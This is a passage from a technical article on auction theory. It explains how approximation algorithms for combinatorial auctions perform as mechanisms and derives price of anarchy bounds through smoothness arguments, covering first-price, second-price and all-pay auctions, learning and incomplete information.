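# How approximation algorithms perform as auctions: price of anarchy bounds from smoothness and loser independence

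## What does it mean for an algorithm to be run as an auction?

An auction collects bids, selects winners and sets what they pay. When many items are for sale and bidders want overlapping combinations of them, selecting the winners is a hard computational problem. A designer may therefore use an approximation algorithm, a fast procedure that finds a good selection but is not guaranteed to find the best one. Algorithmic mechanism design, a field between computer science and economics, studies how such algorithms perform when their input comes from people with a stake in the output. Bidders who must pay what they bid have reason to bid less than the items are worth to them. The algorithm then works from bids that understate those values, and items can go to bidders who value them less than others do. The price of anarchy measures how much value can be lost in the worst case when no bidder can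 gain by changing only its own bid.

### Bidders, values and feasible sets

In a *single-parameter setting* there are $n$ bidders, and each bidder $i$'s only private information is the value $v_i \ge 0$ it places on winning. Feasibility constraints determine which groups of bidders can win together. If a single item is on sale, for instance, at most one bidder can win. *Robust Analysis of Auction Equilibria* (Hartline, Hoy and Taggart, 2023) adds the usual assumption of downward closure, which means that a feasible set stays feasible when a winner is removed.

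A bidder who wins and pays $p_i$ has *utility* $v_i - p_i$. A loser pays nothing and has utility zero. The *welfare* of an outcome is the sum of the winners' values. Payments go from the bidders to the seller, so welfare also equals the bidders' total utility plus the seller's revenue. Proofs of price of anarchy bounds often use this identity.

The standard test case is the *single-minded combinatorial auction*. A seller has $m$ items, and bidder $i$ wants one bundle $S_i$ of them. The bundle is worth $v_i$ to the bidder, and anything less is worth nothing. The seller knows the bundles but not the values. A set of bidders is feasible when no two of their bundles share an item. Single-mindedness is a drastic simplification, though perhaps not an absurd one. In *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham relay a report that bidders for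 timber-harvesting rights in New Zealand were nearly single-minded, since each typically wanted all the locations in one area.

### Why the winners come from an approximation

An *allocation algorithm* $f$ takes the vector of bids $b = (b_1, \dots, b_n)$, but not the values, and returns a feasible set of winners $f(b)$. The obvious choice is to return the feasible set with the highest total bid, but nobody knows a fast way to find that set in a combinatorial auction.

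Lehmann and colleagues show the difficulty by translating a known hard problem into an auction. Given any network, each link becomes an item and each node becomes a bidder who offers 1 for all the links that touch it. Two bidders conflict exactly when a link joins their nodes, so the best set of winners is the largest set of nodes with no link between any two of them. Finding such a set is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class NP. Even a rough answer is hard to guarantee. For any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, a polynomial-time algorithm that always came within a factor $m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ of the best total would imply that randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in expected polynomial time, which few complexity theorists believe.

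So designers settle for less and measure how much less. The *approximation ratio* $\alpha$ of an algorithm compares the best feasible sum of bids with the sum the algorithm accepts, on the worst possible input:

$$\alpha = \sup_{b}\ \frac{\max_{S\ \text{feasible}} \sum_{i \in S} b_i}{\sum_{i \in f(b)} b_i}.$$

An exact algorithm has $\alpha = 1$, and larger numbers are worse. The standard approximation algorithms are *greedy*. They give each bid a score, sort the bids from highest score to lowest, and go down the list accepting every bid that does not conflict with one already accepted. If the score is the bid per item, $b_i/|S_i|$, the worst-case ratio is $m$. Lehmann and colleagues found that dividing by the square root of the bundle's size instead, $b_i/\sqrt{|S_i|}$, lowers the ratio to $\sqrt{m}$, which is essentially the best that the hardness result allows.

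The ratio $\alpha$ applies to the sum of the bids. It guarantees a good sum of *values* only if bidders bid honestly, and whether they do depends on the payments.

### Two ways to charge the winners

The simplest payment rule charges each winner its own bid. An allocation algorithm together with this rule is a *pay-your-bid mechanism*, also called a first-price or winner-pays-bid mechanism.

The other rule, the critical-bid rule, charges each winner $i$ the *critical bid* $\tau_i$ instead of $b_i$. A bidder's critical bid is the lowest bid with which they win when everyone else's bids are held fixed. (Formally it is an infimum, since a bid of exactly $\tau_i$ may win or lose depending on how the algorithm breaks ties.) In a single-item auction that goes to the highest bidder, $\tau_i$ is the highest bid among the others, so the critical-bid rule gives the second-price auction. *Robustness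 in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) gives the example of bids of 5, 10 and 15, where the critical bids are 15, 15 and 10.

An example from Lehmann and colleagues illustrates both rules with two items, $a$ and $b$, and the greedy algorithm that scores by bid per item.

| Bidder | Bundle | Bid | Bid per item | Result | Critical bid | Pays under pay-your-bid | Pays under critical-bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
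| Red | {a} | 10 | 10 | wins | 9.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Green | {a, b} | 19 | 9.5 | loses | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | {b} | 8 | 8 | wins | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Red comes first on the list and wins $a$, which rules out Green, so Blue wins $b$. The accepted bids total 18, while Green alone bid 19, so on this input the optimum is 19/18 times what the algorithm achieves. Red's critical bid is 9.5 because Green would top the list if Red bid any less. Blue's critical bid is zero because Red's win has already ruled out Green, which leaves Blue with no competitor for $b$.

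Lehmann and colleagues proved that a *monotone* algorithm with critical payments is *truthful*. An algorithm is monotone if a bidder who wins with some bid also wins with any higher one, and it is truthful if no bidder can do better than to bid its true value, whatever the others do. Greedy algorithms of the kind above are monotone because a higher bid can only move its owner up the list.

When the bundles are public, the price $\tau_i$ depends only on the other bids, so bidder $i$ faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An honest bid wins if $v_i > \tau_i$, when winning is profitable, and loses if $v_i < \tau_i$, when winning would cost more than it is worth. No other price makes honest bidding optimal. If a winner paid some $p$ below $\tau_i$, a bidder with a value between $p$ and $\tau_i$ would exaggerate to win at $p$. If $p$ were above $\tau_i$, an honest bidder with a value between $\tau_i$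 and $p$ would win at a loss.

The payments must fit the algorithm. The best-known truthful auction, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, selects an exactly optimal set and charges each winner the amount by which its presence lowers everyone else's total. Lehmann and colleagues applied that charge to the greedy outcome in the table. Without Red, the algorithm would serve Green, and the others' total would be 19. With Red, their total is only Blue's 8, so Red would owe 11 after bidding 10 and would have done better to bid low and lose. Chekuri and Gamzu (2009), in *Truthful Mechanisms via Greedy Iterative Packing*, start from this general failure and look for properties that let an approximation algorithm be used in a truthful mechanism.

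### When bidders do not bid truthfully

Under the pay-your-bid rule, a winner who bids its true value always has zero utility, so a bidder must *shade*, or bid below its value, to gain anything. But the rule is easy to understand and can be applied to any algorithm unchanged. In *Algorithms as Mechanisms*, Dütting, Kesselheim and Tardos (2015) describe an ideal in which the designer could use any algorithmic technique to compute near-optimal solutions for the reported bids, without worrying about manipulation. They add that this ideal cannot be achieved with every algorithm.

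Lucier and Borodin (2009), in *Price of Anarchy for Greedy Auctions*, ask when an algorithm can be turned into a mechanism with high welfare at every equilibrium. Dütting and Kesselheim (2015), in *Algorithms against anarchy*, consider the requirements that truthfulness places on an algorithm well understood. They look for a similar characterisation of the algorithms that, with a suitable payment rule, give near-optimal welfare in all equilibria.

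An equilibrium is a set of bidding strategies in which no bidder can gain by changing only their own. Several versions exist, differing in what bidders know and how they may randomise.

In a *pure Nash equilibrium*, the bidders know one another's values, each submits one definite bid, and no bidder can raise its utility by changing its bid while the others keep theirs. In Hartline's example, three bidders with values 10, 20 and 30 bid 10, 20 and 20 in a first-price auction of one item, and the third bidder wins the tie. The winner's utility is 10, and neither loser can win without paying more than its value. If the second bidder won the tie, the third would want to bid just above 20, but there is no smallest such bid. An exact pure equilibrium may therefore not exist, so theorists often work with approximate ones.

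In a *mixed Nash equilibrium*, each bidder may draw its bid at random, independently of the others, and no bidder can raise its expected utility by switching to a different bid.

In a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*, each bidder knows its own value but only the probability distributions of the others' values. A strategy is a rule that turns a value into a bid, and the rule must maximise expected utility for each possible value. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, work out the case of one item and two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. If the opponent does so, a bidder with value $v$ who bids $x \le 1/2$ wins with probability $2x$ and has an expected utility of $2x(v - x)$, which is highest at $x = v/2$.

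A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a joint distribution over the bidders' bids, possibly correlated, in which no bidder could gain on average by committing in advance to a fixed bid. It describes the long-run play of bidders who repeatedly meet in the same auction and adjust their bids with a no-regret learning algorithm, under which no fixed bid would have done better in hindsight.

Every pure Nash equilibrium is also a mixed Nash equilibrium, and every mixed Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Mixed Nash equilibria are also the Bayes–Nash equilibria of the special case in which each bidder's value distribution has only one possible value. A welfare guarantee for a wider class therefore also holds for the narrower classes it contains.

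### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* of a mechanism is the worst ratio of optimal welfare to expected welfare in equilibrium:

$$\text{PoA} = \sup_{v}\ \sup_{b\ \text{an equilibrium for}\ v}\ \frac{\max_{S\ \text{feasible}} \sum_{i \in S} v_i}{\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{i \in f(b)} v_i\right]}.$$

For Bayes–Nash equilibria, the numerator is also an expectation, and the worst case is taken over distributions of values. Hartline traces the price of anarchy to a 1999 paper by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou. Like $\alpha$, the ratio is at least 1, and larger is worse. A price of anarchy of 2 means that an equilibrium may lose up to half the attainable welfare. Some authors, including Hartline and Roughgarden and colleagues, use the reciprocal. Their guarantee that a single-item first-price auction keeps at least a fraction $1 - 1/e \approx 0.63$ of the optimum corresponds to a price of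 anarchy of at most $e/(e-1) \approx 1.58$ in the convention here.

To illustrate the ratio, suppose that the bids of Red, Green and Blue in the table are their true values, that winners pay their bids, and that ties go to Red. Blue can cut its bid to zero and still win, while Red can cut its bid only to 9.5. The bids 9.5, 19 and 0 then form a pure Nash equilibrium, because Green could win only by paying more than 19 for a bundle worth 19. Revenue falls from 18 to 9.5, but welfare is still 18 against an optimum of 19, a ratio of about 1.06. All of that welfare loss comes from the algorithm's approximation, since truthful bids would have produced the same winners. The price of anarchy is the worst such ratio over all possible values and all equilibria, and in some of those cases strategic bidding can also reduce welfare.

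Requiring a bound to hold at every equilibrium is demanding even for truthful mechanisms. Take a second-price auction with two bidders whose values are 10 and 1. If the second bids 11 and the first bids 0, the second wins and pays nothing, while the first could win only by paying 11. Neither gains by changing its bid, yet the optimal welfare is 10 times the welfare achieved. Raising the first bidder's value and the second's bid can make this ratio arbitrarily large. Lucier and Borodin rule out such cases for critical payments by assuming that nobody bids above its value. They don't need this assumption for greedy algorithms under pay-your-bid, because a winner who overbids pays more than its value.

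Computing the price of anarchy by first solving for the equilibria is rarely an option. Roughgarden and colleagues show how soon the trouble starts. Keep the single item and the two bidders, but let the second bidder's value be uniform between 0 and 2. The equilibrium bids become

$$s_1(v) = \frac{4}{3v}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{3}{4}v^2}\right), \qquad s_2(v) = \frac{4}{3v}\left(\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{3}{4}v^2} - 1\right).$$

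The weaker bidder faces stiffer competition, so it bids closer to its value. With a value of 1 it bids about 0.67 and beats a rival who has a value of 1.5 and bids about 0.57, so the item goes to the bidder who values it less. Most asymmetric cases have no closed formula for the equilibrium, even with one item. Bounds on the price of anarchy therefore have to rely on the one property that holds in every equilibrium, which is that no bidder gains by deviating. Smoothness proofs are the standard way to use this property.

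## How does a smoothness proof bound the loss in every equilibrium?

In an equilibrium, no bidder gains by switching to a different bid. This gives one inequality for every bidder and every alternative bid, but a smoothness proof uses only one per bidder. It fixes one alternative bid for each bidder, works out what the bidder would earn by switching to it, and uses the fact that the equilibrium bid earns at least as much.

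### The condition and the bound it gives

Write $u_i(b)$ for bidder $i$'s utility when the bids are $b$, $\text{Rev}(b)$ for the seller's revenue, and $\text{OPT}(v)$ for the highest welfare of any feasible set. The notation $(b_i^*, b_{-i})$ means that bidder $i$ switches to $b_i^*$ while everyone else's bid stays put. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, call a mechanism *$(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth*, for numbers $\lambda, \mu \ge 0$, if for all values $v$ and all bids $b$ each bidder has a deviation $b_i^*$ such that

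$$\sum_i u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i}) \ \ge\ \lambda\,\text{OPT}(v) - \mu\,\text{Rev}(b).$$

In the $i$-th term, only bidder $i$ deviates, and the others keep their current bids. A deviation may be random, in which case $u_i$ is an expected utility. The deviation may depend on everyone's values and on the deviator's own current bid, but not on the other bidders' bids. The inequality must hold for every bid vector $b$, including those that would never occur in equilibrium.

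Mechanisms can meet such a demanding condition because of the revenue term. If current bids are high, a deviator may be unable to win at a good price, but the seller is then collecting a lot of revenue, which counts toward welfare. If current bids are low, the deviations would earn a lot, so in equilibrium the bidders must already be earning at least that much. Syrgkanis and Tardos interpret the condition as approximate market-clearing prices. Roughly, bidders in a $(1,1)$-smooth mechanism could, in aggregate, claim their shares of the optimal outcome at the prices currently paid for them.

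The bound follows in three lines. Let $b$ be a pure Nash equilibrium and $W(b)$ its welfare. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
W(b) &= \sum_i u_i(b) + \text{Rev}(b) \\
&\ge \sum_i u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i}) + \text{Rev}(b) \\
&\ge \lambda\,\text{OPT}(v) + (1-\mu)\,\text{Rev}(b).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the identity that welfare equals utilities plus revenue. The second uses the equilibrium condition, once per bidder, and the third is smoothness. If $\mu \le 1$, the revenue term is non-negative and can be dropped, which leaves $W(b) \ge \lambda\,\text{OPT}(v)$. If $\mu > 1$, the term is negative, but revenue cannot exceed welfare, because a bidder who paid more than its value would do better to withdraw. Replacing $\text{Rev}(b)$ by $W(b)$ and rearranging gives $\mu W(b) \ge \lambda\,\text{OPT}(v)$. Both cases fit into one formula:

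$$\text{PoA} \le \frac{\max(1, \mu)}{\lambda}.$$

The template comes from *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015), which treats games in general. A game in which players minimise costs is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, for any two outcomes $s$ and $s^*$, the costs that players would each bear by switching alone from their strategy in $s$ to their strategy in $s^*$ add up to at most $\lambda C(s^*) + \mu C(s)$, where $C$ is total cost. The same three-line argument then bounds the price of anarchy by $\lambda/(1-\mu)$. One of Roughgarden's examples, traffic on a network where the delay on each road rises linearly with the number of drivers, is $(5/3, 1/3)$-smooth. Its price of anarchy is therefore at most $5/2$, and known worst cases reach this bound.

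Syrgkanis and Tardos adapted this to auctions by treating the seller as an extra player who earns the revenue and makes no decisions. They also dropped the bidders' utilities from the right-hand side, because these can be negative at arbitrary bids, and let a bidder's deviation depend on that bidder's current bid.

### One item, first price

Suppose a single item goes to the highest bidder, who pays its bid. Let $p$ be the highest current bid, which is also the revenue. In the simplest deviation, the bidder with the highest value, $v_h$, bids $v_h/2$ and the others bid zero.

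If the bidder wins with a bid of $v_h/2$, they earn $v_h/2$. If they lose, they earn zero, and $v_h/2 - p$ is at most zero because somebody else is bidding at least $v_h/2$. In both cases the bidder earns at least $v_h/2 - p$. The others earn at least zero, and $\text{OPT}(v) = v_h$, so the auction is $(1/2, 1)$-smooth and its price of anarchy is at most 2.

Deviating to a fixed bid gives a looser bound than necessary. Suppose the bidder's value is 10, and let $\tau$ be the bidder's critical bid, here the highest bid among the others. Since $\tau \le p$, it is enough to show that the deviation earns at least $10\lambda - \tau$, so that its utility plus $\tau$ is at least $10\lambda$ for every $\tau$. The table compares a bid of 5, which loses ties, with a random bid constructed below.

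| Critical bid $\tau$ | Utility of bidding 5 | Utility plus $\tau$ | Expected utility of the random bid | Utility plus $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 6.32 | 6.32 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 4.32 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 2.32 | 6.32 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.32 | 6.32 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.32 | 6.32 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Bidding 5 does very well against a critical bid of 4, but the bound depends only on the worst row, which is 5. A better deviation would move some of the surplus from the middle rows to the ends. The random bid does this by making the utility fall at a constant rate as $\tau$ rises.

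To construct it, suppose a bidder with value $v$ picks a bid $z$ at random with density $f(z)$. A bid of $z$ wins if it exceeds $\tau$ and then earns $v - z$, so the expected utility is the integral of $(v - z)f(z)$ over the bids above $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ slightly removes the winning bids at $\tau$ itself, which reduces the utility at the rate $(v - \tau)f(\tau)$. For that rate to be a constant $\beta$, the density has to be

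$$f(z) = \frac{\beta}{v - z}.$$

Total probability must be 1, and this determines the highest bid $\bar z$ in the range. The integral of $f$ from 0 to $\bar z$ is $\beta \ln\frac{v}{v - \bar z}$, and setting it equal to 1 gives $\bar z = (1 - e^{-1/\beta})\,v$. Against any critical bid $\tau \le \bar z$, the expected utility is then

$$\int_\tau^{\bar z} (v - z)\,\frac{\beta}{v - z}\,dz = \beta(\bar z - \tau) = \beta\left(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\right)v - \beta\tau.$$

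If $\tau$ is above $\bar z$, the bidder always loses and earns zero, while the right-hand side is negative. The deviation therefore earns at least $\beta(1 - e^{-1/\beta})v - \beta\tau$ against every critical bid. Syrgkanis and Tardos give this general form, and Syrgkanis (2012) uses the case $\beta = 1$ in *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework*.

With $\beta = 1$ and a value of 10, the bids range from 0 to 6.32 and average 3.68. The guarantee is $(1 - 1/e)v - \tau$, so the first-price auction is $(1 - 1/e,\, 1)$-smooth and its price of anarchy is at most

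$$\frac{1}{1 - 1/e} = \frac{e}{e-1} \approx 1.58.$$

Other values of $\beta$ give worse bounds here, such as about 2.31 for $\beta = 1/2$ and about 2.54 for $\beta = 2$. Adjusting $\beta$ helps when revenue covers only part of the relevant critical bids, as can happen in greedy auctions.

The calculation for one bidder holds in any pay-your-bid mechanism where a bidder wins by bidding above its critical bid. Only the last step used the fact that there was a single item, to conclude that the highest-value bidder's critical bid was no larger than the revenue. With several winners, the corresponding quantity is the sum of the critical bids of everyone in the optimal set, and nothing so far prevents the revenue from being much smaller than that sum.

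### Why the same proof covers random bids and learning

A bidder who can see the other bids has a more profitable deviation than either of these. The highest-value bidder could offer just over $p$ and earn almost $v_h - p$. In the limit, this gives the smoothness inequality with $\lambda = \mu = 1$ and a price of anarchy of 1, so every pure Nash equilibrium of the first-price auction is fully efficient.

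That argument fails once bidders randomise, because $p$ is then a random quantity that nobody knows when bidding. In some auctions the conclusion is false as well. Roughgarden and colleagues describe two bidders and two items, sold in separate first-price auctions. Each bidder values either item at 1, wants only one and may bid on only one. In one mixed equilibrium, each bidder picks an item by a coin flip and bids at most $x$ on it with probability $x/(1-x)$, for $x$ between 0 and $1/2$. A bid of $x$ then wins with probability

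$$\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{1}{2(1-x)},$$

and so earns exactly $1/2$ whatever $x$ is, which leaves no reason to prefer one bid in the range to another. Half the time both bidders choose the same item and the other goes unsold. Expected welfare is $3/2$ where 2 was possible, a ratio of $4/3$. A proof that every pure equilibrium is efficient would have been no help in predicting this.

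A smoothness deviation cannot depend on the others' bids, and this is why the bound survives randomisation. Suppose the bids come from a coarse correlated equilibrium. Averaging over its joint distribution gives

$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_i u_i(b)\Big] \ \ge\ \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_i u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i})\Big] \ \ge\ \lambda\,\text{OPT}(v) - \mu\,\mathbf{E}[\text{Rev}(b)].$$

The first inequality is the equilibrium condition. The second holds because the smoothness inequality is true for every bid vector, and so also on average. Adding expected revenue to both sides finishes the proof as before. The proof does not require bidders to randomise independently, so the bound covers coarse correlated equilibria as well as mixed ones, with the same constant. Results of this kind are called *extension theorems*.

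The definition of Syrgkanis and Tardos allows $b_i^*$ to depend on bidder $i$'s own current bid, but a coarse correlated equilibrium rules out only gains from deviations fixed in advance, not from plans such as "whenever I would have bid 3, bid 4 instead". For mechanisms that need such plans, the theorem covers only *correlated equilibria*, in which no bidder gains from changing its bid even after learning which bid the joint distribution has selected for it. Syrgkanis and Tardos accepted this narrower result because they wanted to analyse auctions held one after another, where a bidder may have to follow its equilibrium strategy until the right moment to deviate. The first-price deviations above do not depend on the bidder's own bid, so the theorem also covers coarse correlated equilibria of that auction.

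The bound is useful in practice because it also applies to repeated auctions. Suppose the same bidders, with fixed values, meet for many rounds, and each uses a no-regret algorithm. A bidder with no regret towards any fixed bid also has none towards a random mixture of fixed bids, so the randomised deviation is covered. Applying the smoothness inequality to each round and averaging shows that long-run average welfare is at least $\lambda/\max(1,\mu)$ of the optimum, even if the bids never settle down. In a first-price auction, if each of $n$ bidders earns on average $\varepsilon$ less utility per round than its best fixed bid would have earned, average welfare is at least $(1 - 1/e)\,\text{OPT}(v) - n\varepsilon$. Roughgarden and colleagues note that the theory also covers bidders who observe only their own utility after each round. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis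 and Tardos, 2015) extends the result to incomplete information, including the case where each bidder's value changes at random from round to round.

All-pay auctions show why the extension beyond pure equilibria matters. Every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins the item, as when firms spend money competing for a contract. These auctions have no pure Nash equilibria, so a theorem about pure equilibria alone would not apply to them. To prove smoothness, let the bidder with the highest value, $v_h$, deviate to a bid drawn uniformly between 0 and $v_h$, and let the others deviate to zero. Let $p$ be the highest bid before these deviations. The highest-value bidder's expected payment is $v_h/2$ and its chance of winning is at least $1 - p/v_h$, so its expected utility is at least $v_h/2 - p$. Revenue before the deviations is at least $p$, since the highest bidder pays that much.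 The auction is therefore $(1/2, 1)$-smooth, and its mixed equilibria lose at most half the optimal welfare.

The argument also covers some distributions that are not coarse correlated equilibria, because the proof uses only the sum of the bidders' inequalities. Some bidders could gain from their deviations, as long as others would lose enough from theirs. In *The Limits of Smoothness*, Nadav and Roughgarden characterised the exact set of distributions to which smoothness bounds always apply and found it strictly larger than the set of coarse correlated equilibria. They also derived a refined condition that can give better bounds for coarse correlated equilibria specifically.

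### When bidders do not know one another's values

So far we have assumed that every bidder knows all the values. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, bidder $i$ knows only $v_i$ and the distributions of the other bidders' values, so its deviation can depend only on these.

This causes no problem for pay-your-bid mechanisms in a single-parameter setting. Each bidder can only win or lose, so every bidder can use the random bid, whether or not they belong to the optimal set. Bidders outside the set earn at least zero because they never pay more than their value, so dropping their terms leaves the same lower bound as before. Roughgarden and colleagues call this stronger property smoothness with private deviations. The averaging argument then applies directly to any joint distribution of values, including those with correlated values. For the single-item first-price auction, it again gives a bound of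 1.58, which is the smallest possible when values can be correlated.

The difficulty begins when a bidder could win different items. Suppose items $a$ and $b$ are sold in separate first-price auctions and two bidders want one item each. Bidder 1 values $a$ at 10 and $b$ at 9. If bidder 2 values them at 8 and 2, the best assignment gives $b$ to bidder 1, for a total value of 17 rather than 12. If bidder 2 values them at 2 and 8, the best assignment gives $a$ to bidder 1, for a total of 18 rather than 11. The natural deviation is for a bidder to bid half their value on the item they would get in the best assignment, but bidder 1 cannot tell which item that is without knowing bidder 2's values.

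The solution is for bidder 1 to guess bidder 2's values by drawing them from their distribution. Bidder 1 then computes the best assignment for itself and this imaginary opponent, and bids on the item the assignment gives it. The guess will often be wrong, but this doesn't change the bound as long as the bidders' values are independent.

In general, let $s_i(v_i)$ be bidder $i$'s equilibrium bid. Bidder $i$ draws imaginary values $w_{-i}$ for the others and plays the deviation that smoothness prescribes for the values $(v_i, w_{-i})$. Since this cannot be profitable,

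$$\mathbf{E}_v\big[u_i(s(v); v_i)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbf{E}_{v,w}\big[u_i\big(b_i^*(v_i, w_{-i}),\, s_{-i}(v_{-i});\, v_i\big)\big],$$

where the entry after the semicolon is the value that determines the utility. On the right, bidder $i$'s real value $v_i$ appears alongside two sets of values for the others, the imaginary ones that shape the deviation and the real ones behind the bids it meets. With independent values, $v_i$ and $w_{-i}$ together have the same distribution as a complete fresh draw $w$, and that draw is independent of $v_{-i}$. Renaming $v_i$ as $w_i$ therefore leaves the expectation unchanged:

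$$\mathbf{E}_{v,w}\big[u_i\big(b_i^*(w),\, s_{-i}(v_{-i});\, w_i\big)\big].$$

Every bidder's term now refers to the same value vector $w$ and the same unrelated bid vector $s(v)$. Smoothness holds for any values paired with any bids, so the sum over bidders is at least $\lambda\,\mathbf{E}[\text{OPT}(w)] - \mu\,\mathbf{E}[\text{Rev}(s(v))]$. Since $w$ and $v$ have the same distribution, they have the same expected optimum, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The price of anarchy over Bayes–Nash equilibria is again at most $\max(1,\mu)/\lambda$.

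This argument is shorter with revenue on the right-hand side, because revenue depends on the bids and not on the values. In Syrgkanis's version for general games, the right-hand side contains the welfare of players with values $w$ who act as if their values were $v$. To remove that mismatch, the proof uses equilibrium a second time, since no player gains by imitating a different type of itself. If a deviation depends on the bidder's own current bid, Syrgkanis and Tardos add a bluff, in which the bidder also draws an imaginary value for itself and behaves as that type would until it deviates.

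The renaming fails when values are correlated, because a high $v_i$ is then evidence about the other bidders' values and so about the bids that $i$ will face. Drawing $w_{-i}$ from the distribution conditional on $v_i$ does not fix the argument. The bidders' inequalities can be summed only if they are all averages over one common distribution of values and bids, and they no longer would be, because the opposing bids would be correlated with each bidder's own value in a different way.

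A different proof could not avoid this failure. Roughgarden (2014), in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, observes that no general extension theorem exists for correlated values and gives the example of simultaneous second-price auctions for $m$ items. If bidders have diminishing returns from additional items and do not overbid, the price of anarchy is exactly 2 for independent values but grows as a power of $m$ for correlated values.

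### Auctions that charge the critical bid

The second-price auction is not smooth for any $\lambda > 0$, as Roughgarden's smallest example shows. Two bidders value an item at 1 and 0 and bid 0 and 1, respectively. As in the earlier second-price example, these bids are an equilibrium because the overbidder wins and pays nothing, and the other bidder cannot gain by outbidding it. No deviation by either bidder earns anything, revenue is zero, and the optimum is 1, so the smoothness inequality becomes $0 \ge \lambda$.

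The trouble is that a bid of 1 keeps the rival out without bringing the seller any money. Under the first-price rule a high bid by the winner always appears in the revenue. Under the critical-bid rule it may appear nowhere, so Syrgkanis and Tardos added a term for it. They define a bidder's *willingness to pay*, $B_i(b)$, as the most that bidder $i$ could be charged for what it gets under $b$, given its own bid and whatever the others might have bid. For a winner under the critical-bid rule this is its own bid, and for a loser it is zero. A mechanism is *weakly $(\lambda, \mu_1, \mu_2)$-smooth* if suitable deviations always exist with

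$$\sum_i u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i}) \ \ge\ \lambda\,\text{OPT}(v) - \mu_1\,\text{Rev}(b) - \mu_2 \sum_i B_i(b).$$

The new term helps only if something limits it. The *no-overbidding* assumption supplies the limit by requiring that each bidder's expected willingness to pay is no greater than the expected value of what it wins. The sum of the $B_i$ is then at most the welfare, on average, and the earlier three lines lead to

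$$(1 + \mu_2)\,W \ \ge\ \lambda\,\text{OPT}(v) + (1 - \mu_1)\,\text{Rev}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{PoA} \le \frac{\mu_2 + \max(1, \mu_1)}{\lambda}.$$

Here $W$ and $\text{Rev}$ are expected values, and the price of anarchy is defined only over equilibria without overbidding. The theorem of Syrgkanis and Tardos covers correlated equilibria, and it also covers Bayes–Nash equilibria when bidders' values are independent.

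In a second-price auction, let the highest-value bidder deviate to bidding its true value $v_h$, and each other bidder to bidding zero. If the truthful bid wins, the price is at most $p$, the highest bid before the deviation. If it loses, then $v_h \le p$. Either way, the highest-value bidder's utility is at least $v_h - p$, where $p$ is the original winner's willingness to pay. The auction is therefore weakly $(1, 0, 1)$-smooth, and its price of anarchy is at most 2.

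For a single item, the bound of 2 is loose, because every pure equilibrium without overbidding is efficient. If a bidder with a lower value won, its bid would be at most its value, so the highest-value bidder could outbid it at a profit. The bound becomes tight only when several such auctions run at once.

Assuming that bidders don't overbid is reasonable in a single second-price auction, where overbidding never helps and sometimes hurts. Syrgkanis and Tardos point out that it is harder to justify when a bidder takes part in several second-price auctions, simultaneously or in sequence. Overbidding may then be part of a strategy that no other strategy dominates, and no constant bounds the inefficiency of the resulting equilibria. They use the assumption to select among the equilibria of the original auction, and they warn that there may be no equilibrium that satisfies it. Forbidding overbids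 outright could instead remove a bidder's best response, and the restricted game can then have equilibria that the original lacked.

Roughgarden notes that guarantees of this type weaken gradually as the largest ratio of bid to value grows. If bids can be up to $k$ times the values, the sum of the $B_i$ is at most $kW$ and the second-price bound rises from 2 to $1 + k$. In the earlier example with values of 10 and 1, the winner bid 11, so $k = 11$ and the bound is 12, while the actual ratio is 10.

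Syrgkanis and Tardos also analysed a hybrid in which the winner pays its own bid with some probability and the second-highest bid otherwise. When the two payments are equally likely, their formula gives a bound of about 2.2, which is worse than the bounds of 1.58 and 2 for the pure rules. The proof mixes the two deviations in the same proportion as the payment rules, and each deviation suits the other rule poorly, so the higher bound may reflect the choice of deviation more than any actual loss in the hybrid auction.

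## When does a good approximation algorithm make a good auction?

When an auction has several winners, a smoothness proof gives a good bound only if the critical bids of the optimal set add up to at most a small multiple of the revenue. This sum can be far larger than the revenue even when the algorithm has an approximation ratio of 1.

### An exact algorithm with a bad equilibrium

Hartline gives an example with $m$ items and $m+2$ bidders. Each of the first $m$ bidders wants a different item and values it at 1. The last two bidders each want all $m$ items and value the whole set at 1. The algorithm is exact, so it picks the feasible set of winners with the highest total bid. Winners pay their bids. The best outcome is to sell the items separately, for a welfare of $m$.

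Suppose that the two whole-set bidders each bid 1 and the single-item bidders all bid zero. One whole-set bidder wins, pays 1 and has zero utility. If the winner bid less, it would lose to the other whole-set bidder, who could win only by paying more than 1. Because the other single-item bids are zero, a single-item bidder would have to match the whole-set bid of 1 alone, which leaves no profit on an item worth 1. No bidder gains by changing only its own bid, so this is a pure Nash equilibrium. Its welfare is 1, which makes the price of anarchy at least $m$ even though $\alpha = 1$.

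The single-item bidders could win if they acted together. With 100 items, bids of 0.02 each would total 2, and every one of them would gain 0.98. But equilibrium rules out only the gains that a bidder can make alone, and a single-item bidder acting alone faces a critical bid of 1. Those critical bids add up to 100, while the revenue is 1. Hartline calls this an unpriced externality. The two whole-set bidders push the price up against each other, and that price doesn't include what the single-item bidders lose.

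The same auction also has an efficient equilibrium, in which each single-item bidder bids $1/m$, the whole-set bidders bid 1, and ties go to the single-item bidders. This doesn't improve the price of anarchy, which depends only on the worst equilibrium.

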